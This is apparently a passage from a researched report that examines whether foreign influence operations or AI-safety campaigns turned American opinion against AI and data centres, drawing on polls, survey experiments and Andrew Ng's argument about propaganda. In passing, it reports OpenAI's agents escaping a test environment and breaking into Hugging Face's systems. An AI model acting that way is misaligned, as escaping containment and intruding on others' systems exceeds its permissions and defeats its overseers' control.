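There is little evidence that the suspected Chinese posts about AI and energy reached many people. In late August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about the subject (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). X didn't say how many people had seen the posts. Its owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI business that needs data centres. The researcher Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, reports that a colleague at Clemson University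 reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. In June OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the same network, and found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the accounts themselves.

DiResta studied such networks for years at Stanford, and her rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her example is six Chinese and Iranian networks that tried to influence the 2022 American elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes.

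The best case for real foreign influence involves organisations rather than bots. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, describes a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe groups on the American left. Some of these groups have taken up the issue and, in one or two places, helped to block a data centre. The effect is real but small compared with the national opposition. In May, 71% of registered voters opposed having a data centre built near them, up from about half the previous summer.

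The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, nevertheless told Fox Business that some of the foreign propaganda was working. To show that, he would need to compare two groups facing similar electricity bills and building projects, one that saw the posts and one that didn't.

None of this supports the other half of Trump's accusation, about AI taking over the world. The foreign posts in Alethea's report are mostly about electricity, water and who profits from the building boom. Andy Lee Roth, of the media watchdog Project Censored, warned that people might use the report to discredit all criticism of AI, and pointed out that it contains no evidence for that.

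A propagandist's claim can still be true. According to Alethea, the pro-Kremlin Russian propaganda channel Rybar told its readers that American resistance to data centres was "organic". Rybar had an obvious motive to say so, but Alethea, Walker and DiResta agree that most of the opposition is real.

The accusation can also harm people who have nothing to do with China. This year, hundreds of residents protested in Box Elder County, Utah, against a planned 40,000-acre data centre, which they said officials had approved without properly consulting them. Kevin O'Leary, the project's lead investor, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

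## Whether messaging made the public afraid of AI

In November 2025, David Sacks claimed that safety donors had turned Americans against AI. As proof, he compared China, where 83% of people thought AI products did more good than harm, with the United States, where 39% did. "This is what those EA billionaires bought with their propaganda money," he wrote in a post that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reproduced.

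The numbers come from an Ipsos poll of 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. Ipsos asked them whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks (Capstick, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*). Someone could disagree because chatbots make mistakes or because employers might use them to cut jobs, so the 61% of Americans who didn't agree were not necessarily afraid of AI, let alone of extinction.

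A gap between two countries is poor evidence of a campaign's effect, because the countries differ in many other ways. In the same survey, 72% of people in China expected AI to improve their economy, compared with fewer than a quarter of Americans. Trust in government differs too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

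Comparing a country with its own past avoids much of this problem. The American figure rose slightly as the donors' spending grew, when it should have fallen if their money had made Americans less favorable to AI. Ipsos published its first round in January 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It asked again in May and June 2023, when 37% of Americans agreed, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Qualtrics' *The percentage of people who agree that AI has more benefits* lists the results for 2022 and 2024.

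| Share who see more benefits than drawbacks | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% |
| India | 71% | 62% |
| Great Britain | 38% | 46% |
| Germany | 37% | 47% |
| United States | 35% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% |

The gap between China and the United States was 43 points in 2022 and 44 points in 2024, so nearly all of it existed before the warnings of 2023. The American rise could be chance, since Ipsos questioned only about 740 people per country on average, but a large fall would have shown up. Britain fits Sacks's theory even less well. Safety groups such as ControlAI work there, and the government held a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, yet optimism rose by eight points.

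Between 2014 and 2022, donors were mostly trying to persuade elite institutions, not the public. This weakens a reply Sacks could make, that donors began spending in 2014 and had already made the public afraid of AI by 2022.

Critics of the safety movement could cite stronger figures. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. FLI published its open letter in March 2023 and CAIS published its statement on extinction that May, so the rise could reflect a campaign, but its timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT equally well. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI products rose by 13 points across all the countries it surveyed in the same period, which looks more like a response to a product that people everywhere had started using. *Examining Popular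 Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also calls ChatGPT the simpler explanation, arguing that it drew interest and investment, which in turn led to more concern about existential risk.

Later trends also count against the claim that a campaign made the public afraid of AI. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the share of people worldwide who were nervous about AI rose by only about two percentage points, to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by four.

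### What Americans say they fear

In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) suggests that the public had been listening to technology executives, who had warned for years about cyberattacks, mass unemployment and extinction. If warnings did frighten people, some of the best-known ones came from chief executives who could get on television without donor funding.

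In the most detailed recent survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 1,320 Americans said whether they expected AI to do good or harm in each of 13 areas of life. Expectations were positive overall only for medical research. They were most negative for privacy, followed by children's safety online and then jobs. Extinction was not one of the areas listed.

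*Effective AI Outreach* (Wilson) cites an older YouGov poll in which 17% of Americans thought it very likely that AI would lead to human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. But in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

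| Fear | What polls found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 69% expect harm and 6% expect benefit (2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Children's safety online | Negative answers lead positive ones by 50 points (2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Jobs | 71% worry that AI will put too many people permanently out of work (2025) | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Electricity | 77% worry about higher rates (2026) | Lichtenberg |
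| Extinction | 44% think it at least somewhat likely (2023) | Wilson |

These pollsters asked different questions, so the percentages don't give an exact ranking. They do suggest that many people will agree that extinction is possible when a pollster raises it, but usually worry more about their jobs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people and found pessimism about jobs widespread in Germany and Italy as well as the United States.

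In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. When the researchers considered use together with how much people had heard about AI, only use made a difference. If warnings were the main source of fear, one would expect the people who had heard most about AI to be the most worried. But this is only modest evidence against the claim that messaging made the public afraid, because what people had heard about AI includes advertisements for chatbots as well as warnings about them.

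### Data centres and the spring of 2026

The largest recent change in opinion concerned data centres. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked registered voters the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, 43% would have supported a data centre near their home and 42% would have opposed it, according to *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026). By February 2026, 51% were opposed. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reported 70% in late May, and by August opposition had reached three-quarters.

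Lichtenberg reports that other pollsters also date the turn to February and March, though their totals differ. In early March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their areas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), while the Annenberg survey found 49% opposed at about the same time. The Annenberg survey let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter of respondents chose that answer in its summer round.

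Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) describes a survey of 5,428 people in which 52% said they would not support data centres near where people live, another 8% objected only to one in their own community, and 16% were in favour. A critic might suspect FLI's adverts of causing this opposition, but they began on 9 February, six days after the survey ended. They also started in only five states and were about children and work.

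Climate Power is itself a campaign group, and environmental and local groups may well have affected opinion, but their messaging would not be the campaign that Sacks described. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that, among Americans concerned about a local data centre, 50% told Gallup they were worried about water, energy or the wider environment, and only 14% gave a negative view of AI itself as their main reason.

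People were also hearing about actual projects. Lichtenberg cites a count in which local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centres, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. In March, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House pledge to electricity customers, which suggests that politicians thought bills were the problem. The share of voters who called themselves "very aware" of data centres rose from 37% in February to 45% in May, according to the Rainey Center.

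The best evidence that opposition to data centres was separate from fear of AI comes from the Annenberg survey, which asked about both. Between its spring and summer rounds, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, to 61%. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. If stories about dangerous AI had turned people against data centres, their opinion of AI should have worsened as well. Heavy users of AI were also nearly as opposed to a local data centre as people who never used it (60% and 64%).

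Fear of AI may still have contributed. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that most people weighed five or more factors when they made up their minds, so a worry that few people put first could have added to the opposition.

### After 8 September

Attention to the risk of extinction jumped when Jacob Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg compares his thread with a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Sharma's post had about a million views in its first 48 hours. Coxon's thread had more than a hundred times as many within days, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

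In the seven months between them, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, 1,300 lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and data centres had become unpopular. FLI had also been running adverts, and safety groups had been paying video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some of these creators, who normally made videos about subjects such as romance novels, learned in April how to talk about rogue AI. Timing alone can't separate these causes, so months of campaigning may have prepared Coxon's audience.

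Lichtenberg also suggests an explanation that needs no organiser. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so its size doesn't show whether Coxon was right or whether somebody planned the cascade.

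View counts on X measure attention, and people can see a warning without believing it. Heatmap and the Annenberg researchers had finished their surveys before the thread appeared, so their results can't show whether the thread frightened anyone. A poll that repeated the 2023 questions about extinction would help answer that.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate a message from everything else happening at the time. The best is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The main steps were as follows:

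1. They took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.
2. They divided participants into groups. One group read five items about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.
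3. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how serious they would be.

The existential stories did make people more worried about existential risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 (7% of the scale's range) in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

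Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether these stories distract people from present harms, as some critics on the left fear. They found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. The difference disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction talk could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals wouldn't detect.

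This is the critics' strongest evidence that messaging made the public afraid of AI, because it shows that reading about extinction can cause some fear of it. But the participants read five stories in a row because researchers had paid them to, whereas someone scrolling past an advert may ignore it. Each person also took part only once, so the experiments can't show whether the worry lasted.

Safety advocates' own studies also find that messaging can raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about a named victim did so more than statistics. In Wilson's pilot, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of reading. They could probably guess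 what answer he hoped for, so that figure is likely too high.

Other studies have compared messages to find which work best. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last. This kind of test ranks messages against each other but can't show how much any of them would change a person's mind. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in the result, but it didn't favour extinction, which the AI safety movement had talked about for years.

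Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between a warning and an event. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. In late July, Engagious told focus groups that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, it replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script. Still, this suggests that the incident persuaded people whom the three men's warnings could not, although most had to be told about it first.

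There is much less evidence about news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, observe that alarmist stories about AI often take up existential themes. That helps explain where readers encounter the idea, but it doesn't show what share of American coverage uses it or whether that share rose when donors spent more. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after FLI's letter and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

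### Andrew Ng's argument about propaganda

Andrew Ng makes a more careful case than Sacks in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter to his newsletter's readers. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI" and then spread those messages whether or not they are fair.

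Ng's evidence is a large British study that tested alarming messages. He doesn't name it, but it is probably *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt discussed in the newsletter that Reletter summarises. Ng reports that warnings of extinction had largely failed, that warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and that warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He expected many messages on those subjects.

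Organisations do this kind of research. In its Manifund proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British group Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to find out which fears would get people to sign petitions or join campaigns. Engagious says it plans to start with people's present concerns and then use the credibility this earns "to introduce catastrophic risks". Critics can object to this emphasis, as they can to the emphasis of FLI's adverts.

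But Ng's evidence undermines Sacks's claim, since donors can't have frightened the public with a message that failed. The research also suggests that public fears partly shaped the messaging, because campaigners were testing messages to find out what people already feared. Americans were worried about jobs, for example, before Engagious wrote its script.

Ng disputes two beliefs that he thinks propaganda has spread. To the claim that data centres are terrible for the environment, he replies that they are "incredibly efficient for the work they do" and that obstructing them would do more environmental harm than good. Data centres could be efficient at each task and still use a great deal of electricity and water, so this may not reassure people who live beside one. Ng also disputes that AI is behind many recent layoffs. He says companies that hired too many people during the pandemic are blaming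 AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which he calls "AI washing". If so, employers are spreading the misleading message, and safety groups are at most repeating it. He offers no figures for either point in the letter.

He also compares AI with nuclear power, saying that oil companies spent years making people afraid of it and that millions died from air pollution as a result. The comparison shows how much harm exaggerated fear could do. It is weaker evidence about propaganda, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl presumably frightened people too.

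### The missing study of the paid campaigns

None of these studies measured the effect of the paid campaigns. Hoes and Gilardi tested news stories, and Engagious tested scripts in a room. FLI does not seem to have published any measurement of whether its adverts changed opinion, and neither do the groups that sponsor videos or Build American AI, which paid for videos on the other side.

The messaging has probably had a small effect on national polls. The sponsored episode of *SciShow* drew 1.8 million views, which is less than 1% of American adults even if each view came from a different one. Television adverts reach more people, but most viewers watch them less closely than participants in an experiment have to.

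FLI's campaign would have been fairly easy to study. Researchers could have polled people in the first five states and in similar states before the adverts began, and again a few months later. A simple comparison needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift, roughly seven times the Annenberg survey's entire national sample. FLI could have afforded that with a campaign budget of up to $8 million, and could have made the result more reliable by choosing at random which towns saw the adverts first.
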